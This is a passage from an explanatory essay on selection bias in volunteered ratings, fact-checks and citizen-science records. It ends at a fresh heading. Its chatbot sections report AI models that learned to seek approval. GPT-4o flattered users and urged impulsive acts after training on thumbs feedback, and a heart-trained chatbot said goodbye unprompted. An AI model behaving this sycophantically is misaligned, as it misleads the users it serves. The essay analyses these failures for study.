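Reweighting came within 0.2 points of the truth when the simulated users' choices of what to rate depended only on topic, but missed by 25 points when those choices also depended on quality. Within a topic, an analyst sees only how many ratings there are and how many are positive. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the quality of the replies, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users do.

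The most accurate model avoided this by assuming that dissatisfied users are typically about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can learn such facts from their own feedback data. But as the paper reviewer's votes show, operators can't tell from a count of thumbs how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click. The assumption was also fairly close to the simulated behaviour. When the simulated users had no such tendency, the model missed by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings missed by only 2.5.

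Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a commercial system whose ratings suggested 34% quality, while the corrected figure was 83%. The 83% comes from an earlier publication whose core method was off by 26 points in the new simulation. Asking users about a small random sample of replies would be more reliable, as random sampling was for Yahoo's songs.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

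OpenAI reported in a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

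Few users click a thumb, so flattering replies may get a higher thumbs-up rate because of which replies users choose to rate. They would also get a higher rate if every user rated every reply and people simply liked being flattered. Suppose users like 70% of flattering replies and 70% of candid ones, but are twice as likely to click when they like a flattering reply as in any other case. Flattering replies will then get 82% thumbs-up and candid ones 70%. The percentages would be the same if everyone rated everything and liked 82% of flattering replies and 70% of candid ones. Collecting ratings on randomly chosen replies would reveal the selection effect in the first case, but would not remove the preference for flattery in the second.

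OpenAI's account points to the second problem, people's liking for agreeable replies. Before the launch, the company tested the update on a small number of users and compared thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results looked good. Usage patterns include people who never click a thumb, so if those patterns also favoured the update, users' choice of which replies to rate can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each measure, and neither account discusses which replies users rated. An unusual set of rated replies may have made things worse, but the episode provides no direct evidence of this.

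Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call".

Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of both problems. People often use a heart to say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot strongly on hearts, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. This looks mostly like a problem with when people click, since goodbyes would probably have had little advantage if users had rated random replies.

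The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely react positively when a chatbot refuses their request. Getting ratings on more responses wouldn't fix this, since someone who wanted dangerous instructions would probably rate the refusal badly if asked.

In a live test, users gave the strongly trained chatbot 28% more hearts than the original, but its score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%. Hearts alone would have made it look like a clear improvement, just as a bad song recommender can look good when tested on songs that listeners chose to rate.

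After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but some never do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In about one in 2,000, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users continued to express the belief rather than regret it. The data would not show any regret they felt after the conversation ended. But people who still believe a chatbot's false claim have no reason to click thumbs-down, however often they are asked.

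## Volunteers who pick which posts and notes to check

People who believe a false claim have little reason to report it, but their political opponents may be keen to. X (formerly Twitter) leaves much of its fact-checking to volunteers, whose political views can influence which posts they check. In its Community Notes programme, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. They choose which posts to write about and which notes to rate. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

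### How a note gets published

During the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, whoever the raters were, according to Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) in the *Journal of Quantitative Description*. Contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side, so X switched to a method called bridging. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out its main model, which predicts each rating as

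predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The average rating is μ, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The model also uses past ratings to estimate a viewpoint f_u for each rater and f_n for each note, and in practice these largely follow the left-right political divide. The note's helpfulness, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, is i_n. To appear publicly, a note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

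Suppose contributors would give an average note 0.4, and each has a viewpoint of either −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right). With plenty of ratings, the model would score three notes roughly like this:

| Who rates the note, and how | Helpfulness i_n | Viewpoint f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all "helpful" | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Right "helpful", left "not helpful" | 0.10 | 1.00 | No |
| Right only, all "helpful" | 0.27 | 0.67 | No |

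The third note might be excellent, or it might appeal only to right-leaning contributors. The ratings fit both explanations, but the model favours the second because it penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n. A good note can therefore fail because left-leaning contributors chose to rate something else.

The penalty also makes i_n depend on the number of ratings. If a note has k ratings that are on average r higher than its raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict, then approximately

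i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

This has the same effect as starting every note with nine ratings of zero. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold. The rule stops X from publishing a note just because its first few raters happened to like it, but it also holds back good notes that few people choose to rate.

### Checking the other side

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the pilot in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to MIT Sloan's summary, *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check tweets from the other party as from their own, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely.

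Each group checked the other party's tweets more than its own party's, so partisanship must have played some part. If the only difference had been that Republicans' tweets were misleading more often, both groups would have checked those tweets more. If the two groups were equally partisan, the numbers would fit a 2.1-fold preference for checking the other side, with Republicans' tweets also attracting 1.4 times as many checks from both groups. Those extra checks could be because Republicans' tweets were misleading more often, or just because contributors saw more of them.

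Contributors were at least as partisan when they rated notes. Democrats found 83.1% of fellow Democrats' notes helpful but 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans found 87.1% of fellow Republicans' notes helpful but 25.9% of Democrats' notes.

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) analysed ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of contributors supplied a disproportionate share. These people were selective about what they rated and much more polarised than contributors in general. When the researchers reran X's algorithm with different pools of raters, whether a note appeared often depended on a few people.

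X partly checks for this by occasionally showing notes to contributors at random and marking the resulting ratings in its public data. Laprevotte used these ratings to test the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Excluding "somewhat helpful" ratings, 91% of the random ratings were "helpful". So most published notes don't seem to have succeeded only because of who chose to rate them, although contributors who see a note at random can presumably still ignore it.

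### Eighty headlines and a flag button

Partisan motives don't necessarily make fact-checks wrong. In a 2024 working paper, *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues argue that a volunteer may want both to be accurate and to embarrass the other side. Such a volunteer would be most eager to flag false posts by opponents.

To test this, they showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines: 30 false news stories, 30 true ones and 20 entertainment items. The news stories were balanced between ones favouring Democrats and ones favouring Republicans. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to write an explanation each time. Although they were paid, 30.7% flagged nothing.

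The researchers measured political motivation by combining people's dislike of the other party's voters, the strength of their opinions and their political knowledge. They then split the participants in half. The last two rows of the table are calculations from the published counts.

| | Less politically motivated half | More politically motivated half |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,189 | 1,191 |
| Flags | 5,305 | 10,259 |
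| Share of flags that were on false headlines | 61.5% | 77% |
| Share of false headlines that the average person flagged | 9% | 22% |
| Share of other headlines that the average person flagged | 3.4% | 4.0% |

The more motivated half flagged far more false headlines but only slightly more of the other headlines. Knowledge might explain this, as it did for trivia players who picked their own questions. But Martel and colleagues found similar patterns when they looked separately at dislike of the other party and strength of opinion, though people with strong opinions may also know more about politics.

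They then examined real flags from the first months of Birdwatch, January to June 2021. Of the 4,025 people whom Twitter had accepted into the pilot, 74% never wrote a note. Two professional fact-checkers judged 461 of the tweets that contributors had flagged, and their verdicts agreed with 79.4% of the notes on those tweets. Where the researchers could infer a contributor's politics, the flags divided like this:

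| | False or misleading tweet | Accurate tweet | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet favoured the other side | 67.1% | 16.2% | 81% |
| Tweet favoured the flagger's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% | 71% |

Contributors directed five-sixths of their flags at the other side, and those flags were correct slightly more often than flags directed at their own side. More extreme contributors were about as accurate as moderate ones (78.9% versus 79.1%) but wrote twice as many of the checked notes.

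The partisan gap was much smaller in the survey, where the odds that someone flagged a false headline were only about 1.3 times as high if it favoured the other side. On Twitter, contributors placed nearly six flags on the other side's false tweets for every one on their own side's. One likely reason is that everyone in the survey saw the same balanced list, while contributors on Twitter could look for opponents' mistakes. The contributors had also applied to join a fact-checking programme, so they may already have cared more about politics.

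### The posts that nobody flagged

The 77% and 79.4% figures measure precision, the share of flags that were right. The paper calls this the "true positive rate", a term that usually means recall, the share of false posts that people caught. Neither figure measures recall. A contributor who flagged one obvious hoax and ignored a thousand others would have perfect precision but very low recall.

The researchers knew which headlines were false, so the survey can be used to estimate recall. Participants had about 71,400 chances to flag a false headline and did so 11,161 times (16%). This does not measure how many false headlines they recognised, because some people left before finishing and others may have spotted a false headline but not wanted to write an explanation.

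A crowd can have much better recall than its members. If each person has a 16% chance of flagging a false headline, the chance that at least one of ten people flags it is 82%. But at the survey's error rate, there is also a 31% chance that at least one of them flags a given accurate headline, so a platform needs a second step, such as rating the notes. The calculation also assumes that all false headlines are equally easy to spot. If some of them fool everybody, adding people won't help catch those.

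Nobody can calculate recall from the Birdwatch data, because the fact-checkers saw only flagged tweets. To estimate how many false tweets contributors missed, they would also have needed to check a random sample of the rest. Other evidence suggests that many false posts never get a visible note. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, reports on a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of them received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The other 90% includes posts for which nobody wrote a note and posts whose notes never got the ratings needed to be shown.

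Political balance helps with at least some of the gaps. Suppose each contributor who sees a false post has a 6% chance of flagging it if it comes from the other side and a 1% chance if it comes from their own. Now let 100 contributors see each post:

| Contributors | False left-wing posts that nobody flags | False right-wing posts that nobody flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50 left, 50 right | 3% | 3% |
| 90 left, 10 right | 22% | 0.3% |

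Contributors in the balanced crowd are as biased as those in the lopsided one, but each side catches most of what the other ignores. In both crowds, most flags on false posts will come from opponents, so a platform that banned partisans would lose much of its coverage.

This works only for posts that at least one side wants to challenge. About 79% of the pilot's notes concerned political tweets. Neither party has a political reason to challenge a misleading claim about a kitchen appliance, so a crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may leave it unchecked.

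### Labellers without a commander

Volunteers may also respond to one another's choices. One more label might change nothing on a post that already has dozens, but a volunteer could easily decide the outcome for a neglected post. *Private Blotto* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) models this as a game. Its name refers to Colonel Blotto, a problem from 1921 in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In the new version, each private picks a battlefield without a commander.

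The battlefields are M posts. There are two types of labeller, A and B, with fixed views β_a and β_b, and each person labels exactly one post. The platform combines the labels on a post by taking either their median, which amounts to majority rule, or their mean. Labellers care about every post, including those they don't label, and each wants to minimise

cost = Σ |outcome of post − own view| + c × (number of unlabelled posts)

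where the sum covers the labelled posts and c is how much it bothers people to leave a post unlabelled. An arrangement is stable if nobody can reduce their own cost by moving to another post alone.

When there are at least as many labellers as posts, they will cover every post if c, which measures how much they mind posts going unlabelled, is at least half the distance between β_a and β_b. This threshold rises as the two types of labeller become more polarised. Below it, some may prefer to join a dispute over a post that already has labels.

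Under majority rule, a stable arrangement always exists when there are more than twice as many labellers as posts. Otherwise, there are some exceptions, such as three posts with five labellers of one type and one of the other. But stable arrangements can waste a lot of effort. Suppose 60 As and 40 Bs have labelled one post, and three As have labelled another. The As win both posts, and a single B who moved to the second would lose there by three to one. The arrangement is therefore stable, even though four Bs moving together could win the second post.

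If the platform takes the mean, a B who moves from the first post to the second raises the Bs' share of the second from 0% to 25% and lowers their share of the first only from 40% to 39.4%. Moving is clearly worthwhile, so people spread out. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that any stable arrangement under the mean divides labellers almost equally among the posts. But a stable arrangement may not exist, no matter how many people take part, and labellers could then keep moving indefinitely.

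When there are more posts than labellers, some posts must go unlabelled, and the two rules give similar results. A stable arrangement often doesn't exist, but if c is high enough, there is always one in which each labeller labels a different post.

The model suggests that how a platform combines labels affects which posts people label, as well as the verdicts on those posts. Its predictions for Community Notes are less clear, because bridging is neither a mean nor a median, contributors can rate as many notes as they like, and the researchers proved theorems rather than testing the model on behaviour. Labellers in the model also don't care whether a label is true, whereas the survey and the Birdwatch data suggest that real volunteers care at least enough to make most of their flags correct.

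### Notes written by AI

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed letting AI models write notes alongside people, while only people would decide which notes to publish. They expected raters' attention to become scarce, so the system would have to be more selective about which notes it encouraged people to rate. When a post had several near-identical notes, the system could show raters a small, varied selection.

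X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, and AI writers soon outpaced most people. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by mid-November an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor. In June 2026, a system called the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X went on to show. SpaceXAI's Community Notes team built the system and describes it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

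People still influence what these systems write about, because AI writers receive lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot a question such as "is this true?". An AI writer won't see a post that no one has questioned, even if it is false. Even the longest list contained only 73% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded.

Contributors then choose which of the AI's notes to rate. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, followed 31,464 AI notes and about 392,000 human ones from September 2025 to March 2026.

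| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| "Needs more ratings" | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The label "needs more ratings" covers two situations. By the institute's count, 7,040 AI notes, or 22% of the total, actually had too few ratings. A filter against one-sided support held back the other undecided AI notes, about half of the total.

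Among AI notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. The R Street Institute applied each AI writer's success rate to its under-rated notes and projected that enough ratings would add 6,193 published notes, more than doubling the total. This seems much too optimistic, because the success rates leave out all the notes that failed because their support was one-sided. If the under-rated notes failed for that reason as often as the others did, about 26% of them would be published, adding only about 1,800. This lower estimate still assumes that contributors choose which notes to rate without regard to quality. If they skip notes that look pointless, the judgements are missing not at random and the true number is even lower.

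The AI and human notes in the table were about different posts, so the table also doesn't show that AI notes are twice as good. People can write a note on any post, including one that hardly anybody will see, while AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Of the human notes, 18% were shown, compared with 13% of the AI notes.

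That comparison has a different bias. The AI had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average (0.21 versus 0.18). When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. People who rate every note on a post are unusual, but this method ensures that the same people judged both kinds of note.

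Raters in both studies complained more often that AI notes were unnecessary. Some of these notes corrected jokes. AI writers are given only posts that users have questioned, but some of those posts evidently don't need correcting.

### Too few ratings to decide

By June 2026, 54% of undecided notes, human and AI together, had fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs to be published. Miller and colleagues don't give a separate figure for AI notes, but they report that the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of ratings despite making up 41% of notes, so they averaged about 40% as many ratings as other notes. This is partly because the system deletes notes that get poor early ratings, and the team presents it as an efficient use of volunteers' time.

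Waiting longer seldom helps an undecided note. Laprevotte found 178,783 undecided notes, written by people and AI, that had good enough ratings on average but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 69% received none after the third. Most people have presumably stopped seeing the post by then.

X could publish some of these notes on less evidence. Laprevotte tested a rule that accepts a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. The rule also has some safeguards against manipulation. It would have added 35,945 notes over about ten months. Contributors who saw the added notes at random found them helpful 86% of the time, about the same as for notes that X published but the rule rejected. But the rule would make it easier for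 a few accounts working together to get a note published.

The Community Writer instead tries to avoid notes that won't attract enough good ratings. One model predicts which posts will get a published note, and on the longest list it discards 83% of posts. Another checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, but it gives a lot of influence to the first few raters, who chose to rate the note. Both models also learn from contributors' past choices. If contributors have rarely rated notes on a subject, the first model will tend to predict that new notes on it will fail, and the AI will write fewer of them.

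## Citizen scientists who pick where to look

Birdwatchers seldom have a political reason to report one species and ignore another, but few want to go where there are no birds. Ecologists use volunteers' sightings to map species and judge whether populations are growing, so it matters where the volunteers go. Citizen science, or research that relies on volunteers, also includes projects in which people classify whatever image a website shows them. These volunteers decide whether to take part, but they mostly don't pick the images.

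### Going out or taking the next image

Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* that two of the largest outdoor projects, eBird and iNaturalist, work quite differently. eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology launched in 2002, now holds over a billion bird observations. Its users choose when and where to look, then submit a checklist that can include every bird they identified by sight or sound. On iNaturalist, people upload a photo or sound recording of any living thing, and other users help to identify it. Each iNaturalist record therefore covers only one organism that somebody decided was worth recording.

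On Zooniverse, scientists supply the images and volunteers answer questions about them, according to *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*. In its best-known project, Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort galaxies by shape. Because the site decides which image comes next, it can spread the work evenly. *Citizen science*, a paper on a hydrology project called Pattern Perception, reports how many answers volunteers gave when comparing three kinds of map for either similarity or dissimilarity. The target works out at 20 answers per map for each task, and the averages ranged from 20.3 to 22.6. Volunteers could choose between the two tasks, and they did the similarity task about 8% more often. The researchers attribute this to the site listing it first, much as Mechanical Turk workers take tasks from the first page.

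### A few people do most of the work

In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni followed seven Zooniverse projects that started in 2010. Over each project's first 180 days, 100,386 users gave about 130,000 hours of unpaid work. The most active 10% of users made 71% to 88% of each project's classifications, with an average of 79%. Only 27% of users came back for a second day, and they made 85% of the classifications.

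Because of this concentration, a few people's habits and mistakes have a large effect on the results. It doesn't affect which images get examined, since the site chooses the images even for a person who classifies 5,000 galaxies. Volunteers do choose between projects, however. Planet Hunters, a search for planets around other stars, attracted 28,828 users, and Galaxy Zoo Supernovae attracted 3,186.

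In outdoor projects, the most active people also determine where the records come from. Florida Museum's *Scientists conduct large scale study of iNaturalist users* reports that 1% of the 1.7 million registered accounts had uploaded more than 60% of the observations. Many of the other accounts may never have uploaded anything, so the figure probably exaggerates the inequality among active users. In the underlying study, *Observing the Observers* (2021), which covers iNaturalist from 2008 through 2019, Di Cecco, Barve and colleagues found that users typically specialise in one group, especially plants or insects, and rarely record the same species twice.

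Florida Museum's *Highly and casually active citizen scientists contribute equally valuable data* describes research in which very active users sought out places rich in species, while casual users recorded what they came across in their own neighbourhoods. Keeping only the most active users' records would therefore remove many of the records from ordinary streets.

### Roads, cities and large birds

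Most plants don't move, so it is fairly easy to check whether volunteers record them in representative places. *Two decades of Landsat images reveal spatial and temporal dynamics of invasion* compares 1,771 volunteer records of leafy spurge, an invasive weed, with the same number of places where software detected it in satellite images. Half of the volunteer records were within 1 km of a major road, while half of the satellite detections were within 3 km. The satellite detections were closer to roads than random points would be, so part of the volunteer records' clustering near roads reflects where the weed grows.

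Professional collectors also favor places near roads. *Impacts of road networks on the geography of floristic collections in China* found that the average distance between a plant record and the nearest road fell from 19.5 km in the 1960s to 3.6 km in the 2010s. China built many roads over that period, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, because records went from being 62% as far from a road as random points would have been to only 31% as far. In two of the three areas in *Documenting biodiversity with digital data*, herbarium specimens came from closer to roads than iNaturalist records did.

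People also have favourite species. Of 120 users in *Revealing biases in insect observations*, 23 recorded only butterflies and moths. Callaghan and colleagues used eBird totals to predict how many iNaturalist records each of 507 bird species should have in a given US state, then looked at which species had more than predicted. Large birds and birds that gather in flocks clearly did, and there was moderate evidence that common species did too, but colourful birds did not. The researchers think large birds are easier to notice and photograph. This method can't reveal biases that eBird shares with iNaturalist, such as too few visits to remote places.

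Not every preference biases the results. Callaghan and colleagues note that many volunteers record at weekends, which would matter little to someone mapping owls, because where owls live doesn't depend on the day of the week. But a preference for certain seasons can bias estimates. In simulations in *Dynamic Population Models with Temporal Preferential Sampling to Infer Phenology* (2022), observers went out mostly in summer, when the animals were abundant, and a standard model then overestimated how many there were during the rest of the year.

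### Preferential sampling

Suppose an area has 100 squares of equal size, 20 of which contain a certain warbler, and birdwatchers visit those 20 three times as often as the others. For every 60 visits to squares with the warbler, they will make 80 to squares without it, so they will find the bird on 43% of visits, although it lives in 20% of the squares. Ten times as many visits, distributed in the same way, would still give 43%. An analyst could count each square once, however often they visited it, and the error would shrink as they reached more of the unvisited squares. That will take a very long time if birdwatchers keep returning to the same ones.

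Statisticians call this preferential sampling. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, define it as any dependence between the places people sample and the quantity they measure there, beyond what known features of the places explain. It is the geographical version of data missing not at random. In their model, the density of samples at place x is

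λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x))

Here S(x) is how far the true value at x lies above or below the average, α sets the overall number of samples, and β is the strength of the preference. If β is zero, people ignore the value when they choose where to sample. If β is 2, they are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to sample a place where the value is one unit higher.

The model also shows why more records don't help. If the values of S across a large region follow a bell curve with variance σ², then the average among sampled places is

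E[S·exp(βS)] / E[exp(βS)] = βσ²

The true average of S is zero, so the raw mean of the measurements is biased by βσ², regardless of the number of samples. When β is negative, people avoid high values and the raw mean is too low.

Diggle and colleagues simulated a region with a mean of 4, a variance of 1.5 and a β of 2. With these values, the raw mean in a large region would be too high by 3. They then used a standard mapping method, which estimates the value at an unsampled spot largely from nearby samples. The ranges below are 95% intervals from 500 simulations with 100 samples each.

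| Where the samples were | Average error at the spot | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random places | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Clusters unrelated to the values | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Clusters where values were high | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

Clustering alone made the estimates less precise but didn't bias them. So observations clustered along roads may only make estimates less precise, unless where the birds live is related to where the roads are, as it often is. eBird's staff give the example of the scarlet tanager, which people are more likely to find deep in a forest than at its edge.

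### Correcting for where people went

If the analyst knows why people chose the places they did, ordinary adjustment can work. For example, birdwatchers and ducks both favor wetlands, but a model that includes a map of wetlands can compare wetlands with other wetlands. Diggle and colleagues strongly recommend looking for such features first. When no known feature explains the choice, the analyst has to model the choice and the measurements together.

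They did this for lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain, using measurements of lead in moss. The 1997 survey sampled 63 locations, concentrated where the surveyors expected lead levels to change sharply. A survey in 2000 used 132 locations on a nearly regular grid. The estimate of β for 1997 was about −2.2, meaning that the surveyors had oversampled places with less lead. Allowing for this raised the highest predicted concentration from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram.

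The sign of β depended on the assumption that the true average lead level could differ between the two years. Measured lead was much higher in 1997, so if the researchers had assumed that the average stayed the same, they would have had to conclude that the 1997 surveyors favoured polluted places, and the correction would have gone the other way. They also had trouble determining how uncertain β was from the 1997 data alone. The regular grid made the correction far more reliable, much as Yahoo's random songs helped to correct listeners' ratings.

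*Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data* (Kim, Calhoun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to volunteers. About 10,000 people in North Carolina have weather stations at home that report to a public website, and they tend to live in wealthier, cooler neighbourhoods. Maps based on their readings therefore understate the heat elsewhere. Kim and colleagues estimated how densely stations cover each neighbourhood, given its population, and used that density to help predict temperature. They checked the results against a separate campaign in which volunteers carried sensors along set routes. Across four cities, the average correlation for afternoon temperatures rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which still accounts for only about 18% of the variation between neighbourhoods.

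### Reporting what was not there

Many volunteers send a report only when they find something. In *Monitoring Free‐Living Honeybee Colonies in Germany*, researchers asked the public to report on wild honeybee nests and also visited some nests themselves. Volunteers described the colony as alive in 76% of reports, compared with 42% for the researchers. The difference seems to come mostly from volunteers not reporting empty nests. Among active colonies, 59% of those monitored by volunteers had no report the following year, compared with only 3% of those monitored by researchers. If all of the volunteers' unreported colonies had died, annual survival would have been about 13%, close to what the researchers found on their own visits.

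eBird addresses this by asking users whether their checklist is complete, meaning that it includes every species they could identify. They can still go wherever they like. If 40 people reported a kingfisher last year and 80 did this year, kingfishers may have doubled or birdwatching may have. If the number of complete checklists rose from 400 to 800, the kingfisher's share stayed at 10%, and the likelier explanation is that there were more birdwatchers. *Incorporating circuit theory into a dynamic model for crowd-sourced observations* (2024) mentions earlier studies in which population trends based on complete checklists closely matched trends from other data.

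A species missing from a checklist may have been present but hidden, or the observer may not have recognised it. Complete checklists therefore also record how long the outing lasted and how far the person travelled, since three hours in a wood will turn up more species than five minutes. In *Taking a 'Big Data' approach to data quality*, Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015) also treat each observer like a measuring instrument and estimate how good that person is at finding and identifying birds.

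Researchers then discard a lot of data. Several studies follow a procedure by Johnston and colleagues, described in *Citizen science reveals waterfowl responses to extreme winter weather*, that keeps only complete checklists from stationary observers or short trips and removes repeated records from the same place and date. *Spatial and seasonal variation in thermal sensitivity within North American bird species* went further and kept only one random checklist per week from each 5 km² square. *Comparing the reliability of relative bird abundance indices* dropped lists with fewer than five species because the birdwatchers who submitted them had often gone out to find one particular bird.

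Such filters can discard most of the data. In *Broad and Fine Scale Range Shifts of a Species at Risk*, a study of the long-billed curlew, they cut 264,661 checklists to 42,768, a loss of 84%.

iNaturalist has no complete checklists, but researchers can imitate them. If somebody recorded 30 other species in a park and no hedgehog, a model can treat this as weak evidence that there were no hedgehogs. The review *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* reports that this makes maps of species more accurate. It probably works less well for common species, given that iNaturalist users rarely record the same one twice. A regular user with no robins this year may simply have photographed one last year.

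### Points for neglected places

None of these corrections adds records from places that have none. In March 2015, eBird began a game called Avicaching in Tompkins and Cortland counties, New York, which Xue, Davies and colleagues describe in *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*. The organisers picked public places that had no eBird records, especially farmland and forest, and gave points for every checklist from them. Points counted towards a lottery for prizes such as binoculars, and the organisers adjusted the points for each place every week.

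To set the points, they needed to predict how people would respond. Their model starts with the share of outings x_v that a person used to make to each place v, and estimates the fraction of those outings that will move to another place u:

p_uv = exp(a_uv) / Σ_w exp(a_wv)

The score a_uv measures how appealing u is to someone who would normally go to v. It depends on the points on offer, the expected number of species, the distance and other features. The sum runs over all the places w the person could visit. The new share of outings at u is Σ_v p_uv x_v. Software then searches for the points that make the predicted shares as equal as possible. On held-out data, the model's error was 0.26, compared with 0.36 for assuming that people would go where they always had.

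Between June 15 and September 15, 2015, the two counties received 2,522 observations, of which 482 (19.1%) came from Avicaching places. Cortland, the more neglected county, received 202 observations, compared with 87 in the same months of the previous two years combined. A measure of unevenness across all the places fell from 0.017 to 0.013. Xue and colleagues describe the 19.1% as effort that shifted from popular places, though birders may have made some of those trips in addition to their usual ones. The study had no similar county without the game for comparison, so eBird's general growth could explain part of Cortland's increase.

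To test whether the new records were useful, they used Cortland's 2015 data to train models of where four species live, with and without the records from Avicaching places. They then compared the predictions with those of a much larger model that local experts trusted. The scores are log losses, which penalise confident mistakes, so lower is better.

| Species | Without Avicaching records | With them |
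|---|---|---|
| Ovenbird | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Wood thrush | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| White-throated sparrow | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| House finch | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The improvement was large for the ovenbird and the wood thrush, which live in forests, and negligible for the house finch, which is common around houses, where birdwatchers already go. This suggests that the location of the new records mattered. But the models with Avicaching records also had more data, and Xue and colleagues didn't test how much the same number of extra records from popular places would have helped.

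In autumn 2016, eBird used the game to measure a bias as well as reduce it. According to eBird's *Avicaching* (2016), the aim was to get people off the road and into the forest near Ithaca, to find out how much roadside records misrepresent forest birds.

### Volunteers with set routes

In a structured survey, the organiser decides where and when people look, and most of the volunteers have training. Comparisons with free-choice records give mixed results. *iNaturalist and Structured Mammal Surveys Reflect Similar Species Richness* found that the two methods recorded similar numbers of mammal species across the United States, but not the same species. The differences were most strongly related to how many people lived nearby. Either source could be used to estimate how many species an area has, but a conservationist who needs to know which species live there should probably not rely on iNaturalist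 alone.

Satellite tags record where birds go without an observer choosing where to look. *Satellite Tracking and Citizen Science Provide Complementary Insights* compared the landscapes around tagged eastern buzzards with those around volunteers' sightings. The tagged birds were mostly over savanna and cropland, while the areas around the sightings included more city and water. The two sets of landscapes had a similarity of 0.545, where 1 would mean identical proportions of each landscape. The tracking data came from only ten birds, all of them rescued and released.

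Schindler, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) found in *Joint analysis of structured and semi-structured community science data* that adding volunteers' less structured records to a structured survey gave more precise estimates of how common birds were, but not of whether their numbers were changing. Oliver, Meyer and colleagues (2021) report in *Global and national trends, gaps, and opportunities* that enormous growth in records worldwide added little new knowledge about some species groups and regions.

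### Testers who file only failures

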